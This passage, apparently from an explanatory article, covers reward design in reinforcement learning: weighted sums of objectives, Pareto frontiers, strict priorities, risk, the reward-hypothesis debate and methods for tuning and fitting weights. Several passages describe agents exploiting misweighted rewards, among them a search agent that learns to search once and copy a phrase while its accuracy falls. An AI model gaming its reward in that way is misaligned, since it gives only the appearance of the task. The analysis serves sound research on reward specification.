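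The size of the gain is unclear, because two tests of the improved agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. The earlier fall is also uncertain if Verma measured it with the small initial tests, which had about 36 questions per dataset and a margin of error of about 16 points on each. The experiments also did not establish which reward term was responsible, because the run without grounding ran out of memory, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started. An agent rewarded only for correctness made excessive tool calls, and its training collapsed by about step 600.

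### Whether easy terms crowd out hard ones

According to Verma, an agent first learns the easiest ways to earn reward, and searching once and copying a phrase is easier to learn than finding the right answer. Liu and colleagues propose the same mechanism for length. In their runs, models reached almost the full length reward within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness dipped. With GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept improving.

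Liu and colleagues also found that lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many AIME answers exceeded the budget. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

The size of the length weight may explain the final behaviour more simply than the training curves, in which length improved first. The model that earned the length point only for correct answers was 4.6 percentage points more accurate on AIME than the one that could earn it for any answer, but met the budget 12.1 points less often. Under a reward that gives the length point for any answer, the less accurate model scores higher whenever the length weight exceeds 4.6 ÷ 12.1, or 0.38. That matches the sweep, in which behaviour changed only between 0.5 and 0.25. The calculation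 is rough, because AIME was a test set, not the training set, and GDPO applies the weights after normalising the rewards. Still, it suggests that weights of 0.5 and above were too high for a designer who cared more about accuracy.

The search agent's accuracy is also hard to explain by the order of learning alone. If the agent had only learned the easy terms first, its accuracy should have been slow to rise. Instead, accuracy rose and then fell, which suggests that the other terms had come to outweigh correctness or that training had become unstable. Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere, but none of the listed comparison runs varies the weights of the original sum.

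### Differences from a physical controller

The exchange rate works the same way for tokens as for electricity, but correctness is often all or nothing. The cart earns a higher reward for every centimetre closer to the target, while a nearly correct proof may earn no more than a blank answer. When every attempt at a hard question fails, the rewards differ only if length is penalised. Penalising the length of all answers then pushes the model towards shorter attempts, possibly before it has found a solution. Penalising length only in correct answers removes that push, but the model then learns nothing from a group of failed attempts. Partial credit, such as Verma's correctness score, helps with both problems.

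Using more tokens improves an answer less reliably than using more energy moves the cart closer to its target. For partly solvable questions, *To Think or Not to Think* found that accuracy was highest near the average length of correct answers and lower for longer answers. This does not prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since a model may also write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong.

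Questions also vary in difficulty. A weight that suits a small house may not suit an office block, but a heating designer knows which building the controller will run. A language model handles easy and hard questions under the same weight and has to estimate from each question how much effort is worthwhile. Peng and colleagues adjust the penalty using success rates, which are available only in training, where the correct answers are known. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another approach, which is to train the model to follow a token budget stated in the prompt. The user can then allow more tokens for more important questions.

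## Goals that no choice of weights can express

Better weights would fix a misweighted reward, like the one for the traffic bottleneck, but some goals cannot be expressed by any choice of weights, as three controllers show. Controller A uses 1 unit of energy and misses its target by 10 units of distance. B uses 6 and misses by 6, and C uses 10 and misses by 1. None of them beats another on both energy and accuracy, and a designer who wants neither a wasteful controller nor an inaccurate one might well prefer B. The last three columns give the total penalty, in units of energy, at three exchange rates between distance and energy.

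| Controller | Energy | Miss | Penalty at rate 0.5 | Penalty at rate 1 | Penalty at rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | **6** | **11** | 21 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10.5 | **11** | **12** |

No rate gives B the lowest penalty. With energy weight $a$ and error weight $b$, B beats A only if $6a + 6b < a + 10b$, which requires a rate $b/a$ above 1.25. It beats C only if $6a + 6b < 10a + b$, which requires a rate below 0.8, so it can't beat both. A weight sweep, however fine, would jump from A to C at a rate of 1 without finding B.

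### Frontiers with a dent

The straight line from A to C passes through the point where energy and miss are both 5.5. B lies on the side of that line with higher energy and miss, in a dent in the frontier between A and C. The sliding line of equal penalty from the first section therefore last touches A, C or both, but not B. Weights can reach every efficient outcome only if the frontier bulges towards low energy and low error along its whole length.

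*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) is a standard reference for this limit in optimisation, and Vamplew and others described it for reinforcement learning in 2008. Weighted sums are still by far the most popular way to combine several objectives, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested a learner with 11 different sets of weights, and it failed to find solutions in the concave parts of a known Pareto frontier. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the objectives separate while it learns, found most of them.

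A designer can have good reasons to want an outcome that no choice of weights would select. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with both. The mixed site yields less in total, so it is never the most profitable, whatever the minerals' prices, but it lets the owner serve clients with different interests.

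### Choosing between controllers at random

One good objection to the example of the three controllers is that B is no longer efficient if the designer may choose between A and C at random. Suppose the designer tosses a fair coin before each run and uses A on heads and C on tails. The average energy and average miss are then both 5.5, lower than B's 6. Using A with any probability strictly between four-ninths and five-ninths, and C otherwise, beats B on both averages.

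*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. If policies may randomise and only expected totals count, the achievable totals form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, and every efficient outcome is optimal for some positive weights. The guarantee fails if the policy must be deterministic. Little randomness is needed, at least for long-run average costs. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring efficient corners by randomising in at most one state.

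Papers sometimes omit these conditions. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) states as a theorem that a policy is efficient if and only if some weight between 0 and 1 makes it optimal, but does not say that policies may randomise. B is a counterexample if the designer has to pick one of the three controllers. Allowing a weight of 0 is also a problem, because if energy has no weight, a controller that uses 15 units and misses by 1 ties with C, although it uses 5 more units of energy.

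Even when some weights make an outcome optimal, training with those weights may produce a different one. At a rate of 1, A, C and every mixture of the two have an average penalty of 11, so the reward does not favour the even mixture, which uses A and C equally often. Even the slightest change in the weights makes either A alone or C alone optimal. Minimising average energy under the constraint that the average miss is at most 5.5 does single out the even mixture.

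Qiu and colleagues recommend *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which multiplies each quantity's shortfall from its best achievable value by a weight and minimises the largest result. In the example, the best achievable energy and miss are both 1. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 9 for A and C, 5 for B, and 4.5 for the even mixture, so the rule picks the mixture if the designer allows it and B otherwise. The rule may perform less well in practice than in theory. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, a learner using it also found fewer solutions than Pareto Q-learning.

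An ordinary reward cannot reproduce the rule step by step, because the largest shortfall of a total is not the sum of the shortfalls at each step. Roijers and colleagues give an example with two objectives, each with an ideal total of 3 and a weight of 0.5. A run that earns 0 and 3 in one step, then 3 and 0 in the next, reaches the ideal and scores 0. Scoring the two steps separately and adding the results gives −3.03.

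Choosing randomly between A and C also doesn't help when each run matters, because every run either misses by 10 or uses 10 units of energy. The operator of a hundred delivery robots may not mind, since the average miss over a hundred runs will usually be within 1 unit of 5.5. But a spacecraft that flies only once might have a battery that holds 8 units and need to come within 7 units of its target. B would succeed every time, while a random choice between A and C would always fail, because A never gets close enough and C runs out of energy.

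### A threshold on arrival

Suppose a spacecraft must arrive within 1 km of its target and should otherwise save fuel. Controller P misses by 0.9 km and uses 5 kg, Q misses by 1.2 km and uses 2 kg, and R misses by 0.2 km and uses 5.1 kg. P is the best choice because it uses less fuel than R, the only other controller that arrives within the limit. But if the penalty is proportional to the miss, P scores better than Q only when the weight on the miss is above 10 kg of fuel per km, and better than R only when it is below about 0.14, so no weight selects P. Using Q on 70 per cent of flights and R on the rest gives the same average miss as P for an average of only 2.9 kg, but all the Q flights end outside the limit.

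A nonlinear reward fixes this problem. P has the highest return if every arrival outside the limit incurs the same penalty, equivalent to more than 3 kg of fuel. The controller already observes its final position, so it needs no extra information. Zavoli and Federici penalised only the error beyond their tolerance. Doing the same with the limit also works in this example if the penalty exceeds 15 kg of fuel per km.

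A fixed penalty is a less complete fix when there are disturbances, because it discourages failures without limiting how often they occur. A designer who needs such a limit can set a chance constraint, as in the spacecraft case, and use constrained training to search for the penalty.

### A strict priority

A warehouse robot might have to keep its risk of hitting someone as low as possible, and consider energy only when choosing between equally safe policies. Suppose that over 1,000 trips, the safest policy has 1 expected collision and uses 100 kWh, while a riskier one has 1.1 expected collisions and uses 50 kWh. The robot will choose the safest policy if the reward counts one collision as equal to more than 500 kWh. When the number of candidate policies is finite, some large enough weight on collisions always selects the right one.

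No finite weight ranks all policies correctly, though. A wasteful version of the safest policy might have the same single collision but use 200 kWh. Another policy might be frugal and safe on all but one trip in a million, chosen at random, when it acts as the riskier policy would. Under a strict priority for safety, the wasteful version ranks higher because its risk is lower by a ten-millionth of a collision. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the rate exceeds a billion kWh per collision, and an even rarer lapse would require an even higher rate.

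Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no single score of any kind can represent a strict priority. When risk varies continuously, each level of risk needs its own interval of scores to separate frugal policies from wasteful ones. These intervals must not overlap, and the number line cannot hold that many separate intervals. Adding extra state or nonlinear rewards therefore doesn't let a single score represent a strict priority.

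A constraint can give risk strict priority over energy. The designer first trains for the lowest achievable risk, then minimises energy while holding the risk at that level. The constraint needs a small margin, because two learned policies almost never have exactly equal risk, and without a margin energy would hardly ever affect the choice between them. The example of the wasteful robot suggests that most designers would want a margin anyway.

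### Rare large misses

Suppose controller X always misses by 2 metres, while Y hits the target exactly in 99 runs out of 100 and misses by 100 metres in the other. Y's average miss is only 1 metre, so a penalty proportional to the miss favours Y at equal energy use. A squared penalty averages 4 for X and 100 for Y, so it favours X. A nonlinear reward is enough here because the miss is a single quantity measured at the end. A designer can also constrain the share of runs that miss by more than, say, 50 metres.

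The problem is harder to fix when the danger comes from a total that builds up during the run. For example, suppose a drone's battery holds 13 units, and its first leg uses 2 or 8 units, depending on the wind. For the second leg, it can take a direct route, which uses 1 or 6 units with equal chance, or a sheltered route, which always uses 4. The direct route uses less on average, so it is the better choice if the first leg used 2 units. If the first leg used 8, the direct route empties the battery half the time, so the sheltered route is better. A controller that cannot observe its battery level cannot make the right choice in both cases, whatever its reward.

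Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state and action. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, and the ranking must hold for every conceivable sequence of states and actions, no second Markov reward can make the return a curved function of the original return. Under these conditions, a Markov reward cannot express any of the usual formulas for risk aversion.

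Adding information to the state can remove this obstacle. Suppose a designer wants to penalise the square of the total energy used, and a run uses 2 units in the first step and 3 in the second. The squared total is 25, but squaring each step's energy separately gives only 4 + 9 = 13. If the state includes the running total, the reward can penalise the increase in the squared total at each step, which is 4 and then 21, for a sum of 25. A drone's battery gauge already provides the running total.

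### When the right balance depends on the situation

A fixed weight can also fail because different situations call for different balances. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, calculate the resulting loss in a model of AI agents that must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked for a document can send it or withhold it. In some situations people reward sending it part of the time, and in others they never do.

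The agents exist in many copies, and only those that took the rewarded action are copied again. All copies face the same situation, and the same action is rewarded for all of them. If every copy acts the same way, a single unrewarded action eliminates the whole population. The population therefore grows fastest when the share of copies that complete the task equals the share of the time that people reward completing it.

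An agent with fixed weights completes the task with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)}},$$

where $u_T$ measures how much is at stake in the task, $u_C$ measures how much is at stake in the rule, and the weights $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ are the same everywhere. If $\theta_T$ is positive, a valuable enough task pushes the probability towards 1 even where people never reward completing it, so a sufficiently urgent request gets the assistant to send a document that it should always withhold. If $\theta_T$ is zero, the probability never exceeds one half, even where people nearly always want the task done.

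Brennan and colleagues work out an example with 144 equally likely situations, where people never reward the task in 60 of them. Compared with the ideal, the best fixed weights lower the population's growth rate by 0.074 per generation, or about 7 per cent of its size. A policy that counts how often people rewarded the task in each situation loses only 0.005 after 20,000 generations. It overtakes the fixed weights after about nine encounters with each situation.

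The comparison favours the counting policy in one respect, because that policy fits each of the 144 situations separately, while the same two fixed weights apply to all of them. The counting policy also has no data for situations it has not encountered. Brennan and colleagues show that the counting policy can itself be written with one score per action, so the result is not an argument against single scores. The exact loss depends on their model of copying, but fixed weights would raise the same problem for a robot that should save energy in most places and never block a fire exit.

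A designer can let the weight depend on the situation, as Sinergym does when it counts comfort only during the day, or prohibit an action outright. A prohibition holds however much is at stake, but Brennan and colleagues warn that a mistaken one can be harmful because the controller cannot correct it through experience.

### Whether one reward is enough

Much of reinforcement learning rests on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and its abilities. They wrote that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences, and they regarded methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

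Their strongest argument is that a single end goal can determine the trade-offs among the activities that serve it. For example, they describe an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it must divide its effort between finding beaches, storing pebbles and building tools. Nobody has to choose weights for these activities. Holt and colleagues did something similar when they converted a spacecraft's arrival error into the velocity change needed to correct it. The argument is weaker when the end goal has parts that nobody knows how to convert into a common unit, such as comfort and money.

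Vamplew and colleagues reply that learning from a single reward is the special case, because a method that handles several rewards also handles one. They cite strict priorities and trade-offs that lie in a dent in the frontier as goals that a single reward misses. But their strongest argument is practical, and would hold even if one number could express every goal. People seldom get the balance right at the first attempt, and their priorities change. If an agent learns about each objective separately, its operators can change the balance without retraining it from scratch, and can see which trade-off led to an accident.

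If the objectives are kept separate, someone still has to choose between them later. Roijers and colleagues assume that this person eventually combines the objectives into one measure of usefulness, perhaps only in their head, when picking the policy to run.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over possible histories. A Markov reward matches the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

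- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: preferences never run in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with a third, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.
- *Continuity*: if one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second.
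- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by that step's discount factor.

The first four conditions guarantee that a reward function exists, but it may depend on the whole history. With the fifth, the reward function needs only the latest observation and action. The discount factor may vary from step to step.

A constraint on an average breaks the independence condition. If the goal is the lowest average energy with an average miss of at most 6, controller C is better than controller A because only C meets the limit. But when each is mixed half and half with C, the preference reverses, because the mixture of A and C meets the limit and uses 5.5 units of energy, while C mixed with itself still uses 10. Continuity also fails. Raising A's share improves the mixture up to five-ninths, but any further increase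 puts it over the limit. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure.

The case for a single reward is strongest in this form, because anyone who says that no reward can express a goal must say which condition the goal breaks and defend breaking it. Some people would reject completeness, the condition that any two outcomes can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that may be incomparable.

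Other goals break only the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, and gives efficient algorithms that construct a Markov reward for a given task or determine that none exists. One such task is to act differently in two situations, no matter which action goes with which. The right action in one situation depends on the action taken in the other, so a Markov reward can express the task if the state includes a record of that action.

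Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, in which the states and the discount factor stay fixed and the reward must rank every policy exactly as the goal does. They prove that if a goal depends on several expected totals, only a weighted sum of the original rewards can pass. The expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Two policies with the same totals are equally good under the goal, so the reward must give them the same return. A linear function with that property is a weighted sum of the totals. Strict priorities and thresholds on averages therefore fail except in trivial cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

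A suitable reward always exists if it only has to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal. Skalse and Abate's strongest argument for the stricter test is that training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

Some goals concern what a controller could do, such as always being able to return to the start. For example, a delivery robot may need to always keep enough charge to reach its charger. In any one building, a designer can work out which combinations of position and charge are safe and penalise the rest. But the safe combinations depend on the layout, so no single reward expresses this goal in every building.

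The theorems of Bowling and of Skalse and their colleagues do not contradict each other, and both show that a reward cannot express a constraint on an average. They differ on risk because Bowling and colleagues let the designer add information to the state. Skalse and Abate object that designing a reward around one environment's possible histories requires detailed knowledge of that environment, and that the same reward may produce different behaviour elsewhere. This objection is weak when the added information is a battery gauge reading, because a gauge works the same way everywhere, and stronger when the state would have to record a long history. The claim in *Reward is Enough* about risk-averse preferences holds only if the state contains enough of the past.

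Silver and his colleagues still disagree with Vamplew and his colleagues about who should work out the trade-offs, and no theorem settles the question. An agent with one end goal can discover trade-offs for itself, including some its designers would never have thought of. Separate objectives let people inspect and correct the trade-offs, which matters most when they are unsure they stated the end goal correctly.

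## How designers choose and check the weights

Most designers choose reward weights by trial and error. They train a controller, watch what it does, adjust the weights and train again. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had all written a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms by hand until the trained car drove well enough. Togashi's review found that designers of heating controllers do the same.

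### What trial and error can hide

A reward tuned this way may suit only the conditions in which the designer tuned it, such as a particular learning algorithm and length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward. Longer training on a misweighted reward can lower the true reward, as Pan and colleagues found in Riverraid. If the designer then compares several algorithms on this reward, the results favour the one used for tuning.

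Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, describe a version in which food and water lie in different corners of a four-by-four grid. An agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry except when it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible. The reward has only four weights, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, yet experienced practitioners struggled to set them.

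A designer can rank the four conditions sensibly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because training maximises a sum. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for each step without hunger, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. These values favour never eating. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.62 points per step. An agent that goes back and forth eats for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty, walks at least three steps to the water, drinks, and walks back. It earns at most (10 − 3 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ 17, or 0.60 points per step.

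Knox and colleagues accept two reasons for changing a reward after watching a controller: the designer has learned something new about what a good outcome is, or is adjusting guidance terms, such as potential-based shaping, that are kept separate from the true reward.

### Comparing a controller with one that does nothing

Designers can find some faults in a reward function without training a controller. Knox and colleagues compare a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the successful drive first and the crash last. Of the nine published reward functions for which the researchers could estimate returns, seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

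The other two rewards passed this test, so the researchers asked how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. If a drive succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash, driving and parking tie when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Muslimani and colleagues use a toy example with returns of 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. Driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability of success is $p = 5/6$, or five successful drives for every crash. If a full drive is 10 km long, that is one crash every 55 km. To require half a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty from 50 to about 500,000.

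None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the most cautious one favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

With a realistic crash penalty, an untrained car might learn never to move, just as the ANYmal robot learned to stand still when penalties were high. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

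The same check reveals a fault in the plain energy-and-error reward. Suppose a delivery robot must travel 100 metres, which takes 20 kilojoules, and the exchange rate is 1 kilojoule per metre of terminal error.

| Outcome | Energy (kJ) | Terminal error (m) | Total penalty (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Breaks down halfway | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Stays at the depot | 0 | 100 | 100 |

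An operator would rather keep the robot at the depot than have it block a road, but the breakdown has the lower penalty. Changing the weights does not fix this, because any weights that make the trip worthwhile also make a breakdown halfway better than not setting out. At an exchange rate of $R$ units of energy per unit of terminal error, arriving is better than staying if $20 < 100R$, and breaking down is better than staying if $10 + 50R < 100R$. Both conditions reduce to $R > 0.2$.

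The reward needs a separate penalty for breakdowns, and the indifference formula gives its size. If the operator would tolerate at most one breakdown for every 49 arrivals, the penalty $K$ has to satisfy

$$100 = 0.98 \times 20 + 0.02 \times (60 + K),$$

which gives $K = 3{,}960$ kilojoules, almost 200 times the energy used on a trip.

### Rescaling is a choice of weights

Designers often rescale the terms of a reward before tuning because the raw quantities differ in size. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant that should hold its output at a set value with little energy consumption and wear. The squared error was near 4,900 and the consumption near 400, and they argued that simply adding the terms fails because of this difference. They therefore divided the error by 10 before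 squaring it, then set the weight for error to 1 and the weights for consumption and wear to 0.005 each.

| Reward | Error penalty | Consumption penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4,900 | 400 | 12 to 1 |
| Rescaled and weighted | 49 | 2 | 24.5 to 1 |

Dividing the error by 10 before squaring it divides the penalty by 100, so the effective weight on the raw squared error is 0.01, twice the weight on consumption. The new reward therefore did not bring the two terms closer together. A plain sum with the error term counted twice would have the same best policy. Gu and colleagues wanted error to dominate, but they report no runs with the plain sum, so their experiments cannot show that it fails. Error dominates less near the target because it is squared. When the output is off by 10, the error penalty is only 1, half the consumption penalty.

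The choice of rescaling method affects the exchange rate between energy use and error. Suppose a room's heater uses 1 kW on average and 4 kW at most, and the temperature error is 0.5 °C on average and 10 °C at most. If the designer divides each quantity by its maximum and then uses equal weights, the exchange rate is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4 kW per degree. Dividing by the averages instead gives 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2 kW per degree, which is five times as high. Bryson's rule, which divides by the largest acceptable value, would give yet another rate, but the designer probably has an opinion about what is acceptable.

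It therefore helps to convert the weights back into an exchange rate that a resident can judge. Sinergym's default rate is 10 kWh per degree-hour. If electricity cost 30 cents per kWh, the controller would spend up to 3 euros to keep a room one degree warmer for an hour.

### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

The *trajectory alignment coefficient* of Muslimani and colleagues tests many such judgements at once. To compute it, the designer takes these steps:

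1. Collect varied runs, for instance from controllers partly trained on different rewards.
2. Ask someone who knows the task to rank the runs, or to pick the better one in each pair.
3. Compute the return of every run under the candidate reward.
4. Count the pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, $P$, and in opposite orders, $Q$.

The score is

$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}},$$

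where $X$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward and $Y$ those that tie only in the person's judgement. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change it, and neither does potential-based shaping when the runs have the same starting conditions.

For the winter day in the first section, a resident might rank the four policies in this order: heating morning and evening, heating all day, heater mostly off, heating at ill-chosen hours. At an exchange rate of 1 kWh per degree-hour, the reward gives the same order and scores 1. At 0.5, the mostly-off policy comes first, so two of the six pairs are in the wrong order and the score falls to (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. At 2, heating all day comes first and the mostly-off policy comes last, so two pairs are again in the wrong order and the score is also 0.33.

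Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, using a supposed expert's ranking of 12 runs. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward formulas, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the scores. The researchers had generated the ranking from the task's own measure of success, and the study did not count the time a real expert would need to produce one.

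In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing all eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Six saw the score after every change, while the other five saw only the returns of the runs. Policies trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts for the group with the score and 20 per cent for the group without it.

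The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. In the group without the score, the five participants' weights worked 20 per cent of the time on average, and the reported spread is about as large as it can be with that average. One participant's weights must therefore have worked almost every time, and the other four participants' almost never. If one more participant in that group had chosen weights that worked as well, the group's average would have doubled.

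### Fitting the weights to preferences

Participants in the Lunar Lander study changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also wrote an algorithm, Soft-TAC, that finds the weights from the preferences:

1. Compute the returns of both runs in each pair under the current weights.
2. Subtract the return of the rejected run from that of the preferred run.
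3. Pass the difference through tanh, a curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is flat at both ends, and average the results over all pairs. This average is a smooth version of the alignment score.
4. Adjust the weights in the direction that raises the average fastest, and repeat.

The flat ends of tanh limit the effect of mistaken preferences, because a pair whose ranking badly disagrees with its label has almost no influence on the weights. Under cross-entropy, the usual method, such a pair keeps influencing the weights however large the mismatch is, so a few bad labels can cancel the effect of many good ones.

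| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

In the first three tasks, the differences between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy were not statistically significant, and both did much worse than the original reward. Learning from preferences beat the hand-set weights only in Gran Turismo, a racing game, where the preferences favoured shorter lap times. Soft-TAC raised the weight on progress along the track from 1 to 7 and left the other weights unchanged, while cross-entropy set the progress weight to 0.5.

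These methods learn from whatever pairs the designer supplies. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) instead choose each question so that the answer rules out as many weights as possible. Each preference gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy. For example, if a resident prefers heating morning and evening to heating all day, their exchange rate must be below 1.5 kWh per degree-hour. If a resident prefers heating all day to leaving the heater mostly off, the rate must be above 0.91.

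The algorithm keeps track of the region of weights that fit all the answers so far. It then constructs two outcomes that would score equally under the weights at the centre of that region, so that either answer rules out a large part of it. Suppose the exchange rate could be anywhere from 0 to 8 kWh per degree-hour. The first question would be whether the resident would rather use 4 kWh more electricity or put up with one more degree-hour of discomfort. Each answer halves the range, so five answers narrow it to a width of 0.25 kWh per degree-hour. For $n$ weights, the number of questions grows roughly as $n$ times the logarithm of the precision required.

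Shi and Knox report no experiments. The algorithm asks only questions to which either answer would be consistent with the earlier answers, so the answers can never contradict one another. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the algorithm can't detect a mistake, and a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the right weights.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a related method on versions of Pan and colleagues' epidemic, insulin and traffic tasks. Two language models first discuss the task and agree on measurable reward terms, with a plausible range for each. The program then draws imaginary outcomes from those ranges and presents the pair on which the remaining candidate weights disagree most for comparison. The two outcomes differ in at most two terms so that they are easier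 to compare.

With 2,000 simulated answers, the fitted rewards had alignment scores of 0.73 and 0.94 for two versions of the true reward in the epidemic task, and 0.74 and 0.71 for two versions in the insulin task. Few people would answer that many questions, and the researchers generated the answers from a copy of the true reward that they had fitted to the same runs they used for testing. This overlap may have raised the scores.

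### Treating written weights as evidence

Often the designer has already written the weights and nobody is available to answer questions about them. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a controller should treat written weights as evidence about what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. On the winter day, any exchange rate between 0.57 and 1.5 leads the controller to heat in the morning and evening. A designer who wrote 1 and liked the result could equally have meant 0.7 or 1.4, and the difference could matter in another building.

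The method has four steps:

1. Find the behaviour that the written weights produce in the environment the designer had in mind, and add up each reward term over a run. Call the list of totals $\tilde\phi$.
2. For each candidate set of true weights $w$, calculate how good that behaviour would be, which is $w\cdot\tilde\phi$.
3. Give each candidate a probability proportional to

$$\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

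Here $P(w)$ is the candidate's probability before anyone saw the written weights, and β is the designer's assumed skill at writing rewards. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the other weights the designer could have written.

4. Draw several candidates from this distribution. In the new environment, choose the plan whose worst result among them is best.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and the target, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map, so the written reward gives no evidence about the correct weight. The method therefore plans for the worst case and avoids lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally entered lava more often. The method still helped when the robot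 had no separate input for lava and relied on 50 raw measurements. It did less well when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The cautious choice also depends on what the designer takes as the default. Suppose that in a new building, 12 kWh of heating would remove 10 degree-hours of discomfort, and the right exchange rate lies between 0.57 and 1.5 kWh per degree-hour. If the default is to leave the heater off, a cautious controller leaves it off, because heating could turn out worse by the equivalent of 6.3 kWh. If the default is to heat, the same controller heats, because switching the heater off could turn out worse by 3 kWh. In the grid world, the default that worked best was average behaviour on the designer's map,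 but the researchers expect the right default to vary.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now carry out the trial and error themselves. A model writes several rewards as code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best reward based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods. The paper's main comparison covers six published methods on up to 21 simulated control tasks, usually with five rounds of eight rewards each.

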